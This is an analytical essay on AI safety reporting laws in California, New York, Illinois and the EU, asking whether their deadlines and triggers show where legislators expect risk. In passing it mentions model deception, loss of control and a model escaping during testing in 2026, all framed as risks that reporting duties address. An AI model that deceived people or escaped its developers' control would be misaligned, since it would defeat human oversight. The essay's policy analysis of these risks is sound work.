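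The committee's case for transparency reports was also about missing information. The committee repeated the California Report's comparison with the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their own models. That is a good reason to make them publish their findings, but it does not mean the danger begins on the day of release.

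Legislators rarely make companies report things that nobody considers a problem, so a duty to report at a given stage shows at least some concern about that stage, but not that legislators worry about it more than other stages.

### One incident, two deadlines

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words, but California allows 15 days to report one and New York allows 72 hours. Because the two laws cover the same events at the same stages, the difference in deadlines can't be explained by legislators expecting danger at different stages.

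There is little sign that legislators in California and New York disagreed about urgency. When the California committee compared SB 53 with the version of RAISE that New York's legislature had passed, it noted that the reporting times differed significantly but did not argue that 15 days suited the danger better. New York's governor had also proposed 15 days before she accepted 72 hours in negotiations.

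California's drafts are further evidence against a close link between the length of a deadline and urgency. Legislators later narrowed the July 2025 draft's definition of an incident. According to the committee's July analysis, that draft counted a loss of control that caused only financial damage, and it counted deception by a model even if the deception did not show a higher catastrophic risk.

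The remaining incidents were more serious on average, but the limit stayed at 15 days. Legislators would have had a reason to shorten it if they had based it on urgency. The 24-hour notice may partly explain why they didn't, because it already covered the most urgent cases.

The length of a deadline is also a poor guide to urgency when comparing different kinds of report. A transparency report is due by the time a model is released, while a developer has 24 hours to warn the authorities that a model may be about to cause a death. A company can finish a transparency report in advance because it chooses the release date, but it cannot prepare for an unexpected emergency in the same way.

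The EU code shows the same difficulty. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death. The drafters probably did not consider the disruption worse than a death. They appear to have borrowed both limits from other EU rules, and the difference makes sense if speed matters most when the authorities can still limit the harm. A quick report cannot save someone who has already died, but it may help the authorities stop a failure in one part of a power grid from spreading.

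The California committee justified the 24-hour notice by writing that law enforcement could respond quickly in ways that the Office of Emergency Services might not be able to. It also expected the developer to send the office a report within the usual 15 days. Here, the law's two deadlines do reflect a judgement about urgency, because they apply to the same kind of incident and the committee explained the shorter one.

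### Four other explanations

At least four other explanations could account for the deadlines. They are compatible with each other, and each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Deadlines it explains best |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators copied other laws and industry practice | The same wording and numbers appear in several places | The internal-use summaries and 24-hour notices in New York and Illinois; the code's limits of 2, 10 and 15 days |
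| Legal power begins at the market | Duties begin when a company offers a model to others, and research is exempt | The Model Report, and the lack of an EU internal-use summary |
| Legislators chose events that are easy to establish | Triggers are numbers, dates or visible harms | The EU's two-week notice, and the states' transparency reports |
| Legislators bargained with industry | Duties become weaker where companies object | The states' incident reports, which mostly follow an injury |

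The evidence that legislators copied earlier laws is strongest in Illinois. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the state's law as modelled on those of California and New York.

Because of this copying, the same triggers in three state laws are closer to one judgement about risk that two other states found acceptable than to three independent judgements. Illinois legislators could still have had their own views. The bill's sponsor said she wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*.

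Legislators also copied what companies were already doing. The California committee noted that developers already tended to publish model cards at release, and Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise what Anthropic and many competitors already did. Release may have become a deadline simply because companies already published something on that day.

Copying does not explain where the first version of a rule came from, or why New York kept its 72-hour deadline when it adopted so much of California's text.

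The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to regulate its internal market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research before they go on the market. This makes it natural to ask for a Model Report when a model goes on the market, but not for regular summaries of internal use.

The two-week notice fits this explanation less well, because it can be due before a model exists. The explanation also fails for the American states, which can regulate what companies do within their borders as well as what they sell. All three require summaries of internal use. New York's disclosure statement also applies to companies that only develop a model, so a lack of legal power probably does not explain why the state does not require notice of a training run.

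Some deadlines are tied to events that are easy to establish. A company can calculate its training compute and knows when it releases a model. It is much harder to say when internal use becomes "extensive", and with a report due every three months, no one has to identify that moment. Legislators were aware of such problems, and SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can check.

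The last of these aims is the hardest to achieve because outsiders usually cannot see how much computing power a company used. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Release is therefore the easiest deadline to enforce, since journalists and customers notice when a company launches a model without a report.

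Deception by a model does not fit this pattern. It has no obvious date and may cause no visible harm, and experts may disagree about whether it raised the risk. Legislators probably included it because they were worried about it.

The September committee analysis lists the changes that narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". One limited certain incidents to those that actually caused harm, and another moved internal-use assessments from public documents to confidential summaries. The committee did not identify which opponents asked for which change, but the list is direct evidence that bargaining affected the reporting triggers.

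Bargaining changed the deadlines less in California. Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, called quarterly summaries unnecessary. They also objected that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days, and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. The legislature kept both reporting periods and did not add the time to correct violations.

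The July draft let each developer set its own schedule for reporting on internal use, and the later version made reports every three months the default. Legislators may have asked for more regular reports in return for keeping them confidential, but the committee did not describe it that way.

### Training runs and internal launches without notice

None of the three state laws requires a developer to announce that it has started a training run or that its staff have started using a model. The internal-use summary may reveal the model later, but developers submit it on a schedule rather than when internal use begins.

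Suppose a large developer starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 February 2027. The run lasts 150 days, and on 1 July the company finishes its first assessment of the model's internal use. It sent California its last summary on 30 June, so the next is due on 30 September. The state might not learn of the model until that date, 241 days after training began, assuming no reportable incident occurs and the company has not released the model.

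If the company intended to sell the model in the EU and calculated its computing needs on 31 January, it would have to notify the Commission by 14 February. The Commission would know about the model 228 days before California did.

The first argument for earlier notice is the California committee's view that the most serious risks may come before release. A thief can copy a model's weights while the model is still in training. Legislators knew this, because all three state laws require a large developer's safety framework to cover the security of unreleased weights. But the developer has no duty to report the theft of those weights if it injures no one. Models can also escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

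Early notice that a model exists would let officials ask what the company plans to test, who has access to the weights, and who will be on call if something goes wrong. They could also find staff with the right expertise before an emergency.

One reply is that such a notice would contain little useful information. When a training run begins, the company knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but not what the finished model will be able to do. Most large runs will not lead to an emergency. The state offices that receive reports also have no clear power to stop a run, so they might do nothing with a notice that one had started.

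Another reply is that notices would burden companies. Bommasani and colleagues favour incident reporting partly because a company has to report only when something happens, while notices would be due for every run. A list of unreleased models and their locations would also appeal to thieves. The three business groups similarly warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain internal-use summaries.

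The paperwork should take very little work. Any model above the states' computing threshold is also above the EU's lower one, so a company that plans to sell the model in Europe must already prepare a notice for the Commission and could send California a copy. The security concern is more serious, but a state notice could leave out the location of the computers and details of the training method.

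The objection about usefulness is stronger. A notice at the start of training would help officials prepare but give them little information about risk. A notice at the start of internal use would be more valuable, because by then the company has a working model and should have test results.

Legislators would have to define when internal use begins, since engineers run a model constantly while they train it. They could adapt the state laws' definition of deployment, which excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. A company would then have to give notice when it first let its staff use the model for other work, such as writing software for customers. Using the model to build the next one would also have to count as other work, because it is one of the uses that most needs watching.

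New York could probably require a notice of internal use under its new office's power to consider additional reporting requirements. The RAISE Act gives information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of safety frameworks as examples, but does not limit the office to these.

### Why triggers reveal more than lengths

The duty to summarise internal-use risks is the best evidence that a trigger can reflect where legislators expect risk. The other explanations do not account well for why California created it, because the company is not yet selling the model, outsiders cannot see when internal use begins, and business groups opposed the reporting schedule. The committee explicitly linked the duty to danger before release. The evidence is strongest for California because New York and Illinois copied its duty.

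The lack of a deadline tied to an event, such as the start of training, is much weaker evidence of where legislators expect risk. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before they began training a frontier model. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether companies used them in risky settings, but he did not argue that training was safe.

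SB 53 has no equivalent duty before training, probably because its supporters wanted a bill the governor would sign. The committee described it as a much narrower successor written after the veto, but still said it would give some insight into the process from initial training onwards. This suggests that legislators were still concerned about training a year later.

Legislators may also leave out a duty because they expect to get the information at another stage. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could be exempt from some mandatory incident reports if they test their models thoroughly before release and publish a summary. A state that adopted this idea would receive fewer reports after release, even if it were just as worried about incidents.

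Deadline lengths are useful mainly for comparing urgency within one law. SB 53's 24-hour deadline, compared with its 15-day one, shows that California wanted faster action when lives were in immediate danger. But readers can infer almost nothing about where either state expects danger from the difference between California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours.

The proposals now before California address both the incident deadline and what must be reported. If legislators followed the expert panel's advice to cut the deadline to 48 hours but kept the present definition of an incident, they would receive the same reports sooner. If they also required reports of near misses, or a notice when staff began using a new model, they would show that they wanted to hear about danger before anyone was hurt.
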